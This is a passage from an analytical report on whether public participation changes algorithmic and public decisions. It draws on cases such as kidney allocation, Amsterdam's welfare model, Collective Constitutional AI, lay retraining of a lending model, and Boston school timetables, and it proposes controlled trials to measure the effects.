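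| Representation | Up to 15 recipients and advocates | Doctors, officials, a few recognised patient representatives and people who came to meetings or wrote in |
| Result | Fewer variables, then a pilot and cancellation | Two proposals rejected and a new rule adopted |

The affected people had no power to decide in either case, but patients helped change the objective of the kidney score, while welfare recipients changed only some of Smart Check's inputs. One reason is that the patients were debating which rule to use, while the welfare recipients were debating whether to use a model at all. Every donated kidney has to go to somebody, so people who opposed one rule had to argue for another, and a compromise between years of life gained and years spent waiting was possible. Amsterdam could manage without a model, as the Participation Council wanted, and removing a few variables did not offer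 a compromise on whether to use one.

The two conflicts also divided people differently. Young and old patients competed for the same kidneys, and both had doctors on their side. In Amsterdam, welfare recipients and their advocates were united against the department that paid their benefits, and the outside bodies that the city consulted had approved the plan. Federal officials could force the transplant network to rewrite 20/80, but the Participation Council had no ally with that kind of power until the pilot was over.

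Simulation changed what people could argue about. A 60-year-old could see roughly how the life-years rule would affect people that age and object before it took effect. The Participation Council, by contrast, had to judge Smart Check before the city tested it on recent applications. If the city had shown members the figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants and for caseworkers, they might still have said no, but they could also have said what they thought of the city's metric.

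The Participation Council represented welfare recipients more directly than the kidney process represented patients, but had less effect. More time would have helped, since three meetings are few for a model with 15 inputs and several competing metrics. However, the kidney process's ten years also did harm, because while the transplant community debated, the old rule kept giving some of the longest-lasting kidneys to people who could use them for only a few years.

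## Measured effects on participants, models and the people affected

Amsterdam's welfare model and the American kidney score each went through one process, so nobody can compare what happened with what would have happened without the public. Experiments allow that comparison, but most of them measure only how fair people think a system is. Participation could also change the fairness objective, the model's behaviour, and the lives of the people the model judges. Each of these four levels needs a different comparison:

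| Level | What could change | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | How fair people think the system is | The views of similar people who had no say but got the same decisions |
| Objective | The groups, the metric and the tolerance | The objective that staff wrote down before they consulted anyone |
| Model | Approval rates, error rates and accuracy | A model that the same developers built to the staff's objective, with the same data and budget |
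| People affected | Loans, debts and hardship | Similar people whom the other model judged |

An effect at one level may not produce an effect at the next. The lender's panel could satisfy all its members and still choose the metric that staff had already picked. It could also choose a stricter tolerance that the lender's model already meets, which would change the objective without changing anyone's loan.

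### Does having a say make a system seem fairer?

An early experiment on this question used snacks. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, put 71 people into 23 groups of two to seven. Each person told a program how much they wanted each item, such as a chocolate bar or a bag of crisps, and the program divided the food. Participants rated the fairness of the result from 1 to 7. They then saw how the program worked and what everyone had asked for, and rated the same result again. Finally, they could try out other divisions, discuss them as a group and change the result before rating it a third time. Averaged over all 71 people, the ratings were:

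| | Result only | After the explanation | After the chance to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of their own share | 5.4 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Fairness of the whole division | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.9 |

Only 22% of the groups changed the original division. Many participants tried other divisions, found none better, and became more satisfied with the original. The explanation had mixed effects. Some people had felt bad for a member who got items they themselves would not have enjoyed, and were reassured to see that this person had wanted them. Others learned that they had done much better than someone else. Among the 44 people who were initially most satisfied with their own share, the average rating fell from 6.5 to 5.9. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because people who give an unusually high rating tend to give a lower one when asked again.

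Every group went through the three stages in the same order, and members first talked to each other in the last stage. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of control from the effect of conversation, and 26 participants said it helped to have others acknowledge them. The participants were also dividing a few dollars' worth of food among themselves, whereas a refused loan applicant can't renegotiate with the person who got the loan.

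*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) tested the effects of control and explanation separately. People were significantly more willing to use a model if they could adjust its predictions. Charts showing how the model reached its predictions had a small effect that could have been due to chance. However, the experiment didn't measure perceived fairness, and its participants were in a position more like a loan officer's than an applicant's.

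These experiments gave people some control over a particular result. The lender's panel would instead choose a rule for thousands of strangers, who may not care much that the panel exists. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception* reports two experiments with more than 3,000 Germans. In each of ten choices, participants picked one of two imaginary public algorithms or neither. The algorithms predicted burglaries or skin cancer, and differed in cost, how many cases they caught, who could inspect them, and whether stakeholders had no role, gave opinions or had to consent.

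Respondents preferred algorithms that involved stakeholders, but it made no clear difference whether stakeholders gave consent or only opinions. Respondents cared somewhat more about transparency than about stakeholder involvement, and most about how well the algorithm worked. In the first experiment, they valued letting the police see how a burglary algorithm generally worked about as much as catching another 4.5 burglaries in every 100. They also preferred a cheap algorithm that caught 10 burglaries in 100, with no transparency or stakeholder involvement, to having no algorithm.

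The researchers describe these gains as small. However, the weakest burglary algorithm caught only 5 in 100, so another 4.5 would nearly double that. The respondents matched the German population by age, gender and region, but their answers are weak evidence of what people want in the districts where the police would send more patrols. Still, most of a lender's applicants probably won't be impressed that a panel chose its metric.

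People's attitudes are also easy to change without giving them any power. Fulay and colleagues increased trust in simulated decisions that participants could not have changed. Judgements of fairness also depend heavily on whether people get the decision they want. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), researchers told online workers that an algorithm had reviewed their work history and decided for or against them. Workers rated the algorithm as fairer when it favoured them, and this affected their ratings more than learning that it was biased against particular groups. If the lender's panel led it to approve more loans, satisfaction might rise for that reason alone, so a survey should compare people who got the same decision.

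### Objectives that the public wrote

Two AI companies have compared the public's rules for chatbots with rules they had already written. This is the right way to measure a change in the objective, although neither exercise set a limit on a gap between groups.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public control of technology, asked about 1,000 Americans how a chatbot should behave (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). Participants wrote 1,127 statements and voted on one another's. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant entries, then reworded the statements with broad support as principles for training a model. About half of the ideas in this list overlapped with Anthropic's own principles. The public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities.

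The researchers then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. They tested both with questions that invite stereotypes. For example, the models might be given a description of an old person and a young person and asked which one is forgetful, when the text gives no way to know. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine characteristics, including age, race and disability. The two models did about equally well on tests of mathematics, language and helpfulness.

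This comparison is some of the best evidence that public input can change a model's measured behaviour without an obvious downside, because the two models differed mainly in their principles. But it doesn't show that the principles had to come from the public, since a list written by Anthropic's staff with the same emphasis on impartiality might have produced an equally unbiased model. The researchers also made many choices between the votes and the training, such as which statements to merge and how to word them. And a chatbot that avoids stereotypes in a quiz could still rank loan applicants unfairly.

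The experiment had only a small effect on Anthropic's products. For its Claude 3 models, released in March 2024, the company kept its own list of principles rather than adopting the public's, and added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025 on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* reports that more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared these rankings with those its existing rules implied. People mostly agreed with the rules, and the company turned the disagreements into proposed changes. It adopted some of the proposals but rejected one that would have allowed political content tailored to particular groups, because of the risk of mass political targeting. It postponed another,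 on erotic content for adults, saying it needed more research.

OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting popular proposals, which is more than many conveners do. But the company chose the questions, drafted the proposals and decided which to accept, so the exercise was consultation on Arnstein's ladder. The exercise also measured changes to a document, and a separate test would be needed to show that the models then behaved differently.

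### Retraining a lending model on lay feedback

Researchers have also let people change a model directly, without first agreeing on an objective. *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies with a model that approved or rejected loan applications based on 49 facts about each applicant. Participants had 20 minutes to look through the decisions, mark unfair ones, and change how much weight the model gave to facts such as income or owning a car.

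If a participant marked a decision as unfair, the researchers added that application to the training data with the opposite outcome, so a rejected applicant became an example of a good borrower. The researchers then retrained the model and tested it on other applications.

In the first study, 58 people gave feedback without seeing its effects. In the second, 66 people watched two fairness metrics change after each piece of feedback and could undo their last step. The table gives the results of combining all participants' feedback. For the first study, it covers the version that used only decisions marked as unfair.

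| Measure | 58 people: before | 58 people: after | 66 people: before | 66 people: after, using marks | 66 people: after, using marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 65.0% | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| Approval ratio, gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Approval ratio, marital status | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Approval ratio, age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
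| Error gap, gender | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Error gap, marital status | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Error gap, age | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The approval ratio is the least-approved group's approval rate divided by the most-approved group's, so 1 means the rates are equal. The error gap measures how far the model is from equalised odds, so 0 is best.

In the study with 58 people, feedback made the model slightly fairer on most of these measures and lowered its accuracy by 1.6 points. The gap between marital groups in how often creditworthy people got loans also fell, from 0.23 to 0.19. But the gaps in predictive parity widened, for example from 0.02 to 0.03 for gender. A convener who reported only the metrics that improved could make the feedback look like a clear success.

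The results with 66 people were worse, although these participants could see what they were doing. When the researchers used both marks and weights, the loan approval rate of the least-approved age group fell from 68% to 53% of the most-approved group's rate. For gender, the ratio fell from 85% to 78%, below the four-fifths standard the model had previously met. The version that used only marks still counts as fair for gender but this one does not, although Taka and colleagues describe the gender changes as slight enough that the results remain fair.

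Participants probably didn't intend to make things worse for any age group. Of the 66, 44 changed the weight on age, and on average they reduced it slightly. Many of them also increased the weights on owning property and type of income, which on average roughly doubled. Older applicants are more likely to own property, so those changes may have brought back the influence of age indirectly, through property ownership.

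Combining the feedback also reversed its effect on the error gap by age. The researchers built a separate model for each of the 66 participants, using only that person's marks and weights. On average, the gap fell from 0.34 to 0.32 in these personal models, but it rose to 0.42 in the combined model. Many people had commented on the same few applications because everyone saw the list in the same order, so the combined training data contained repeated and sometimes contradictory examples. A lender that tested each person's feedback separately would have wrongly expected the combined model to narrow the gap.

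Some of these changes could be noise. The study with 66 people tested its models on only 1,000 applications, so a change in a ratio from 0.85 to 0.83 means little. Reversing outcomes at random would probably also reduce accuracy and change the gaps between groups, so the comparison doesn't show that participants' judgement made the difference. The researchers could have tested this by retraining the model on the same number of randomly reversed decisions.

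More fundamentally, this method turns opinions about fairness into false records of who repays. Someone might mark a rejection as unfair because the applicant deserved a second chance, without believing that the applicant would repay. The retrained model would then rate such applicants as good risks. The method is therefore poorly suited to a panel that has chosen equal opportunity, which depends on accurate records of repayment.

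The screen showed only group metrics, which also didn't match what many participants wanted. When asked what fairness meant to them, 31 of the 66 chose treating people the same whether or not the law protects them, which the researchers interpreted as counterfactual fairness. Another 25 chose avoiding disproportionate disadvantage to protected groups. Counterfactual fairness barely changed in the combined model, so those 31 people had little effect on what they cared about most.

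### What happens to the people affected

Taka and colleagues used records of past loan applications, and Anthropic's test questions described invented people, so these experiments didn't decide whether anyone got a loan. WeBuildAI's fairer distribution of food came from a simulation. The kidney rule and Amsterdam's pilot affected real people, but neither had a comparison that could isolate the effect of participation.

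The evidence is thin partly because these effects take so long to appear. The lender has to wait two years to find out who repaid. Counting extra approvals isn't enough, because some of the extra borrowers will default.

### What the project records leave out

Collections of participatory projects are much larger than these experiments, but they mostly describe how people took part. Mushkani counted the stages at which people took part in 131 projects. A project could count at several stages:

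| Stage | Projects out of 131 |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation of the system | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Training the model | 16 |
| Developing the model | 9 |

In the 57 projects in the evaluation row, people helped to evaluate an AI system, but the projects may not have evaluated participation itself. Mushkani gives no count of projects that measured what participation changed, so the share that report outcomes is unknown. To find out, someone would have to go through the documents behind all 131 records and note, for each of the four levels, whether the project reported a result and what it compared the result with.

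Many of the records come from a review by Magaña and Shilton, who studied 95 projects to connect participatory methods with ideas about trustworthy AI. The two collections overlap, so together they cover fewer than 226 distinct projects. The review synthesizes frameworks, methods and shared tasks, and such a synthesis can show what projects did without showing whether it worked.

The atlas's selection criteria favour successful projects. Each project needed public documents describing a way for people to influence decisions, so a workshop that the convener ignored would often leave nothing to include. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, and about half the projects are in North America or Europe. The atlas lists 79 projects as active but has an end date for only 29 of the 131, which makes it hard to tell how many closed quietly. Because 96 of the 131 began in 2021 or later, many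 have had little time to produce long-term results.

Different collections can give opposite impressions of when people take part. An article from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes participation as concentrated in the early stages, including data collection and model development, and less common in deployment and monitoring. In the atlas, model development is the rarest stage and governance the second most common. Mushkani deliberately looked for oversight arrangements such as public registers of algorithms, which may explain much of the difference. Neither pattern reliably shows what organisations do in general.

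### Costs and harms

Conveners often underestimate the effort of taking part. The 66 people who retrained the lending model rated the mental demand at 17.2 and the effort at 17.0 out of 21. Participants complained of too much information or too little time in 17 responses, although they praised the screen as clear in 11. Taka and colleagues recommend giving people at least an hour. They paid £10 an hour, so another 40 minutes for everyone would have cost about £440. Payments for both studies totalled less than £700, and it seems unwise to save money on participants' time when a rushed answer could make a model less fair.

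A panel takes far more of people's time. The 20 members of the lender's panel who aren't staff would spend a combined 840 hours in meetings. If the lender then ignores them, they have lost that time and may trust the lender less than if it had never asked. Bozzon and Liao warn that participation can even disguise labour. The people marking unfair decisions were also producing training data, which a company could keep using long after it had stopped considering what they said about fairness.

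Showing people a metric can also make it harder for them to object. In the snack experiment, one person wanted to give an item to someone who valued it more, and the recipient agreed. When a third member pointed out that this would lower the giver's score, the recipient became uncomfortable and the group left the division unchanged. Because their scores were good, seven participants found it hard to say they were unhappy. On the lender's panel, a refused applicant might similarly hesitate to criticise a model that meets its tolerance.

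Participation can also shift blame onto the participants. Twelve participants in that experiment concluded that any bad result was the participants' fault for entering their preferences badly. A lender might welcome that reaction and tell refused applicants that people like them had chosen the rule. The lender built the model and makes the decisions, so it should be accountable for those decisions even if others chose the metric.

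### A controlled trial for the lender

A company can test these effects during ordinary business. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* describes a 15-day experiment in an Alibaba warehouse that compared tasks assigned by an algorithm with tasks assigned by a person. The researchers studied how fair workers thought the process was and how productive they were. It had nothing to do with participation, but it measured attitudes and behaviour together in a real workplace. A lender with 20,000 applications a year could do something similar in five steps:

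1. Before the panel first meets, staff write down the groups, metric and tolerance they would choose. The panel's statistician keeps this document sealed until the panel has decided.
2. The lender recruits a second panel in the same way, tells its members that their decision is for research only, and keeps the two panels apart. If they choose very different objectives, the result depends heavily on who happened to get a seat. Letters and fees would cost about €31,600 more.
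3. Developers build one model to the staff's objective and another to the first panel's, with the same data and budget. A tester who doesn't know which is which measures both on every metric that anyone proposed.
4. Both models score each new application. If they agree, the lender follows them. If they disagree, a computer chooses at random which model to follow.
5. For two years, researchers track serious debt problems among the people on whom the models disagreed, including those the lender refused. They use credit records and surveys, since the lender's own files cover only its borrowers.

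Step 4 makes the trial much more sensitive. Suppose the models disagree on 8% of the 20,000 applicants, or 1,600 people, and each model decides for 800 of them. If about 12% of these people would normally get into serious debt, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.5 percentage points. If the lender instead split all 20,000 applicants between the models and compared everyone, the difference among those 1,600 people would have to be about 16 points for the same chance of detection, because the other 92% would get the same decision from either model and only add noise.

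The lender can survey the attitudes of applicants for whom both models give the same decision. Half of them, chosen at random, would get a decision letter that explains the panel's role, and the rest would get the usual letter. Both letters would be true. With about 175 replies from each of four groups (approved and refused, with and without the explanation), the survey could detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. It would measure the effect of knowing about the panel, but not the effect of serving on it, which 24 people are too few to show.

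The trial needs the panel's consent, because the panel's mandate says the lender will carry out its decision, and the trial would delay that for some applicants. A lawyer must also confirm that both models are lawful, and the lender should tell applicants about the trial before they apply. If the panel considers the staff's model clearly unjust, it should refuse consent. The lender could still complete the first three steps, which put no applicant at risk. If those steps showed that the two models make nearly identical decisions, a trial on real applicants wouldn't be worth running.

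Even a successful trial would compare only one panel's objective with one staff's. To learn whether panels generally help, a regulator could recruit 20 lenders and randomly choose ten to hold a panel. With so few lenders, the comparison would reliably detect only very large effects, of about 1.3 standard deviations. Detecting smaller effects would require many more lenders, or several trials that all measure the same things.

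## When participation changes the decision

Trials like the one just described are rare even outside AI. The best available evidence on when public input changes what an authority does comes from comparisons of hundreds of public decisions on issues such as roads, budgets and pollution.

### Which proposals Spanish towns carried out

In *Cherry-picking participation*, Font, Smith and colleagues (2018) traced what happened to 571 proposals from 39 processes that Spanish municipalities ran between 2007 and 2011. The processes included advisory councils and participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend part of a municipality's money. The researchers sampled up to 20 proposals from each process and, in 2014, used documents and 162 interviews to find out what the municipalities had done. The municipalities had carried out about 36% of the proposals in full, rejected or dropped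 about a third, and altered or only partly carried out the rest.

The table gives the predicted chances from the researchers' statistical model, which allows for the other factors:

| Comparison | Carried out in full | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Both politicians and civil servants fully supported the proposal / they did not | 46% / 17% | 20% / 50% |
| Low cost / high cost | 49% / 24% | 21% / 44% |
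| Outside funding / none | 49% / 31% | 21% / 36% |
| In line with existing policy / challenged it | 42% / 26% | 24% / 40% |
| From a participatory budget / from another process | 51% / 30% | 19% / 36% |
| Process with facilitators, outside consultants and good information / with none of these | 45% / 24% | 23% / 44% |

A town's size, wealth and experience of participation made no clear difference. Font and colleagues conclude that towns cherry-pick proposals, and that many of the successful ones would probably have happened anyway. But the figure for official support may be too high, because researchers asked about it years later. An official whose town had built a playground might wrongly remember having supported the idea from the start. The overall success rate is probably too high as well, since the worst processes left no records to sample.

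The result for participatory budgets is more useful to someone designing a process. Towns had usually set the money aside before residents met, and residents often helped to check that the work was done. Asking the hypothetical lender to correct how its records count late payments would resemble the cheap proposals in this study. A strict tolerance that reduces profits would resemble the expensive, challenging ones, so it needs a mandate more than the correction does.

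### Environmental decisions and the authority's own goals

If officials mostly do what they already wanted, participation may only appear to work. Jager, Challies and colleagues (2019), in *Does Participatory Governance Benefit Environmental Outcomes?*, tested this with 307 published case studies of environmental decisions in 23 Western democracies. For each case, they recorded who took part, how people communicated, how much influence officials gave them, and how well the resulting decision protected the environment.

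More participation was associated with stronger environmental protection, but most of that association disappeared once the researchers controlled for the authority's own environmental goals. Authorities that wanted strong protection also tended to run more intensive processes. Deliberation and giving participants influence over the decision still predicted stronger protection, but simpler forms of communication did not. The group's later work on 305 of these decisions was more favourable to participation. Communication, delegated power and broad representation all still had some effect after a similar adjustment, and delegated power was the most consistent predictor.

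In *Pathways to Implementation*, Jager, Newig and colleagues (2020) likewise found the strongest effects where people communicated intensively and had the power to decide. Newig, Jager and colleagues found that how much participants learned had no significant effect on environmental outcomes once they accounted for the process and its context. A convener who spends the whole budget on explaining fairness metrics may therefore get a panel that is well informed but has no effect.

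The effect of participation also depended on the setting. Including citizens helped in disputes over where to put unwelcome facilities, and intensive communication helped where earlier attempts at a decision had failed. Including representatives of interests that exploit natural resources was associated with weaker environmental protection. However, these studies measure how well the decision protected the environment, not whether participants got what they asked for. For example, a panel of loggers with full authority could change a decision completely, but the result would score badly if it weakened environmental protection.

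### A vote in 49 Indonesian villages

Willing authorities choose more open processes, but an experiment can avoid this problem by assigning the process at random. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) studied villages that each had to propose two projects to a national development programme, one from the whole village and one from its women. Seventeen villages were randomly assigned to choose their projects by a vote of all adults, or of all women for the women's project, and 32 were assigned to use the programme's usual meetings. About 48 people came to a typical meeting, most of them officials or representatives of village groups, while about 800 voted in a typical election.

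The elections barely changed the kind of project the whole village proposed. Roads and bridges made up 59% of these projects after a vote and 61% after a meeting. But the share of villagers who said a project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher where people had voted, and overall satisfaction with the programme was 13 points higher. Villagers were also 17 points more likely to say they would contribute labour, money or food. Satisfaction was still higher after Olken controlled for which project the village chose.

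Voting did affect where projects went, and villagers told Olken they cared more about a project's location than its type. Women's projects moved towards poorer hamlets, the small settlements that make up a village. Projects for the whole village moved towards less populous and more central hamlets. Only 17 villages voted, so the experiment could also have missed a moderate change in project types.

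In both groups of villages, hamlet meetings drew up the list of projects to choose from, so the vote did not change that stage. Women's projects in the voting villages were located in poorer places, but the types of project were closer to what village leaders preferred. Olken suggests that poorer women had little part in drawing up their hamlets' lists, so they voted for a nearby road because a nearby well was not on the ballot. If the lender let all its applicants vote on three metrics that its staff had picked, it might likewise end up with more satisfied applicants but much the same model.

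Olken's experiment compared two kinds of participation, so it can't show what officials would have chosen alone. But its results do mean that a convener can't judge from satisfaction whether a process changed the decision.

### Boston's school timetable

In 2017, Boston's public schools held a competition to redesign their bus routes and start times. A team from MIT won with an algorithm that could search for a timetable in about half an hour. The district set the goals, which included later starts for teenagers, earlier finishes for young children, lower costs and a fairer distribution of good start times between racial groups. The consultation reached about 10,000 students, relatives and staff, according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). People could comment on the goals, but the consultation didn't make clear how the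 changes would affect their own children's days, and families couldn't try other settings.

The School Committee, which governs the district, approved the new policy unanimously. It would have changed start times at 105 of the 125 schools, NBC Boston reported. The share of students in grades 7 to 12 who started at 8 a.m. or later would have risen from 27% to 94%, according to CBS News' *More Boston Students Get Later School Day*. The plan also did well on the district's measure of fairness. About 54% of students in each major racial group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m. Under the old timetable, only 39% of white students did, and they were the only group for whom that slot was the most common.

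Some children's start times moved from 9:30 to 7:15. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, about 80 spoke against the plan at a meeting, and five city councillors asked for a delay. Parents had no formal veto, but the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the times on 22 December, within weeks of the vote. Chang wrote in a letter, which appears in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, that the changes had disrupted families more than the district intended.

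The district kept the parts that caused families little disruption. The new bus routes saved $3 million to $5 million a year, but the district gave up as much as another $15 million by dropping the timetable. It also kept the committee's policy, including measurable objectives for future timetables, according to *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, from INFORMS, a professional body for operations research. But the new start times had not taken effect when K-12 Dive looked back on the project two years after the competition.

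It is hard to say whose interests the protest served. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito describes helping to write a newspaper article against the plan and then having second thoughts. Photographs showed that nearly all the protesting parents were white, in a district where white families made up about 15%. Yet the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and a civil rights lawyers' group also opposed the plan, because poorer households would find it harder to rearrange work and childcare. The district's fairness measure counted who would get a good start time, but not how much each family would have to change to use it. Including that disruption in the objective might have produced a better timetable, but the protest restored the old, unequal one.

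### San Francisco tries again

Two of the MIT researchers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, later worked with Zhen Lian on school start times in San Francisco. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* describes an interactive approach that gives policymakers time to weigh transport costs against other effects. The tools let them explore thousands of possible timetables, according to the Darden School of Business, and the district saved more than $5 million on buses. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that the district changed the times at all 133 schools in 2021.

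This suggests that people accept a change more readily when decision-makers can compare alternatives before committing to one. But the tools were for policymakers, so the San Francisco case is weak evidence for giving parents more control. A California law was also about to require later start times, which made the old times harder to defend. And the change came as schools reopened after the pandemic, when many families had to make new arrangements anyway.

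### Child-welfare scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County sought bids for predictive tools in 2014, before it held public meetings about the resulting child-welfare tool. The public therefore had little chance to decide whether the county should build one. Since August 2016, the tool has scored reports of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. Residents and advocates could comment, and the county paid for an outside ethical review, but its Department of Human Services made the final decisions.

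The county restricted the score to the decision about whether to investigate a report, and does not show it to the caseworker who visits the family. This protects families, because a high score could prejudice the visit. It is unclear how much the public influenced this restriction, since the county was also taking advice from researchers and ethicists. The staff who screen calls had a more visible effect. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that these workers, by overruling some scores, narrowed the gap between Black and white children that the tool alone would have produced.

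Allegheny County kept its tool despite outside pressure, including critical news coverage, objections from civil liberties groups and reported federal scrutiny over disability discrimination. Oregon dropped a similar tool in 2022, weeks after a news investigation of Allegheny's. One possible reason for the difference is that Allegheny's leaders had spent years building their tool and defending it in public, so they had more to lose by giving it up.

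### Los Angeles's homelessness questionnaire

For years, Los Angeles used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to help decide which homeless people should get housing first. It gave points for problems such as illness, drug use and exposure to violence, and Black people tended to score lower than white people. The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority worked on a replacement with university researchers and a community advisory board that included frontline staff and people who had been homeless.

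The board could discuss how questions were worded, how staff asked them and what should count as vulnerability. It couldn't create more housing, so any change in the ranking would help some people and disadvantage others. Members knew things that weren't in the researchers' data, such as why someone might hide drug use from a stranger who seems to control access to a flat. The project proposed clearer questions and a new way of scoring the answers. Researchers could have reweighted the scores without a board, but it would have been harder to find out why the answers were unreliable.

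Almost everyone involved already wanted a new tool, and the questionnaire's developer had announced in 2020 that it would phase the questionnaire out. The board therefore influenced how the authority made a change it had already decided to make. That influence may not last, because in April 2025 the county voted to move more than $300 million a year from the authority to a new county department, which never made the board any promises.

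### How strong the evidence is for each condition

The table ranks seven conditions by how well the evidence supports them, not by how much a convener can do about them.

| Condition | Evidence from comparing many processes | Evidence from algorithmic cases |
|---|---|---|
| Officials already agree | Strong in Spain, and consistent with the environmental studies | Los Angeles |
| Participants have authority to decide | Fairly strong in the environmental studies, with support from participatory budgets | Almost none, because conveners rarely give it |
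| The request is cheap and specific | Strong for cost, none for being specific | Boston's bus stops |
| Outsiders apply pressure | Weak | Boston and Oregon, but not Allegheny |
| People take part early | Indirect, from Indonesia | Mixed |
| Staff and money stay in place | Little, apart from the effect of outside funding | Los Angeles |
| The convener has to reply | None | None that isolates it |

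Agreement with officials comes first, and participants can't simply create it, but they can look for it. For example, if the lender's loan officers also dislike how the model treats irregular incomes, refused applicants should find that out before the vote and make the proposal jointly with them.

Authority to decide ranks second and is the most useful condition for a convener, who can grant it in writing. It also protects participants when a sympathetic manager leaves. Participatory budgets combine this authority with reserved money and checks by residents, so we can't tell from the Spanish results how much each contributes. The lender should copy all three by giving its panel a binding vote, a budget for carrying out the decision, and access to the test results.

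Cheap requests are more likely to succeed, but participants who ask only for cheap things won't change the main decision. When Boston's algorithm showed that younger children could have shorter walks to the bus at little cost, the district, which already wanted shorter walks, cut the maximum for most students from half a mile to a fifth of a mile. Specific requests probably do better because outsiders can check whether the convener complied, though Font and colleagues didn't measure this.

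Outside pressure can stop a system quickly, as it did in Boston, but protesters are poorly placed to negotiate a detail such as a five-point tolerance. Pressure from someone with legal authority is more precise. Federal officials made the designers of the American kidney rule change how it used age, and California's law limited which timetables San Francisco could keep. In Spain, the involvement of other public authorities made no clear difference to whether towns carried out proposals, so involving an authority may not be enough on its own. The effect of elections is harder to assess. Boston's plan collapsed even though the mayor had won re-election the month before the protests.

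Taking part early helps only if the important choices are still open and people can see what those choices would mean for them. Boston consulted thousands of people before it approved the timetable, but most families learned only afterwards how the timetable would affect them. Both conditions held for the kidney patients, which was not the case for Amsterdam's welfare recipients. The two deadlines in the lender's mandate are meant to ensure both conditions.

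The case for continuity is mostly common sense, since somebody has to remember the agreement and pay for the annual tests. But continuity can also protect a bad decision, as critics of Allegheny's tool might point out. A duty to reply has the least evidence, because none of these studies separates its effect from those of the other features of a good process. It takes so little effort that a convener should accept it anyway, but participants shouldn't give up a vote to get it.

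### Was the convener already willing?

A sceptic could argue that conveners' willingness, rather than participation itself, explains nearly all of this. On this view, willing conveners share power, pay for good facilitators and carry out the results, while unwilling ones hold a short consultation and ignore it. The environmental studies support much of this argument, since the authority's goals accounted for most of the apparent effect in the 2019 analysis.

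Some findings don't fit this explanation. Delegated power still predicted stronger environmental decisions after researchers adjusted for the authority's goals. In Spain, better-run processes had more success, even though process quality was almost uncorrelated (0.06) with official support for the proposals. Boston's officials clearly wanted to keep their timetable but lost it. The first two findings are open to doubt, because case studies may describe an authority's goals with hindsight, and a town that pays for facilitators may be more committed in ways nobody measured.

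A larger trial could provide better evidence. Suppose 40 public agencies seal their preferred fairness objectives in advance, as in the lender's trial, and agree to accept a binding panel if selected by lottery. The lottery assigns 20 agencies a binding panel and 20 an advisory one. The panel and staff disagree in 12 agencies of each kind, and researchers can tell who prevailed only in these cases. If the final objective follows the panel in 10 of the 12 binding cases and 4 of the 12 advisory ones, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. The two groups were equally willing, on average, to accept a binding panel, so the difference would come from the authority to decide. Researchers would also need to check two years later that the agencies had kept to the objective.

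That trial would include only agencies willing to enter the lottery. To learn about reluctant organisations, researchers need laws that require some organisations, but not similar ones, to involve stakeholders. For example, a legislature might require a panel for any system that affects more than 50,000 people a year. Researchers could then compare systems just above and just below that threshold, provided that organisations couldn't easily adjust their numbers to avoid the requirement. If panels changed objectives even among organisations that never wanted one, the sceptic would be wrong.

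A change can also require both willingness and participation. A lender's head of credit may want to treat group B better but not know that the records misrepresent irregular incomes. The panel supplies that knowledge, and the head of credit has the authority to use it. The change then cannot be attributed to willingness or participation alone.

### Companies and models used in many countries

Almost all of this evidence comes from public bodies, whose officials answer to voters, hold public meetings and publish at least some records. A company has fewer reasons to change a decision when people object. Boston's parents shared schools and a city hall, and each could read the new start time on a list. But people refused by a lender rarely know one another, and they can't tell from the refusal letter whether a different fairness metric would have got them the loan.

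The findings on cost and on agreement with insiders probably apply to companies too, since managers also prefer requests that are cheap and suit their plans. The findings on delegated power may apply where a contract or law makes the delegation hard to reverse, because otherwise a company can withdraw a panel's authority when profits fall. Pressure on companies would have to come from regulators, courts, large customers or employees. A public agency that buys a model could contractually require the supplier to accept the objective set by the agency's own panel, rather than only asking the supplier to consider it.

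The Spanish municipalities ranged from about 4,000 to more than 3 million people, and size had no clear effect on whether they carried out proposals, so size alone may not be the obstacle. But they shared one legal system, and each process concerned one place. When a credit model is sold in a dozen countries, discrimination laws, vulnerable groups and the reasons people miss payments differ between them. A panel of 24 would have two members from each country, and those two would lose every vote in which the other 22 disagreed with them.

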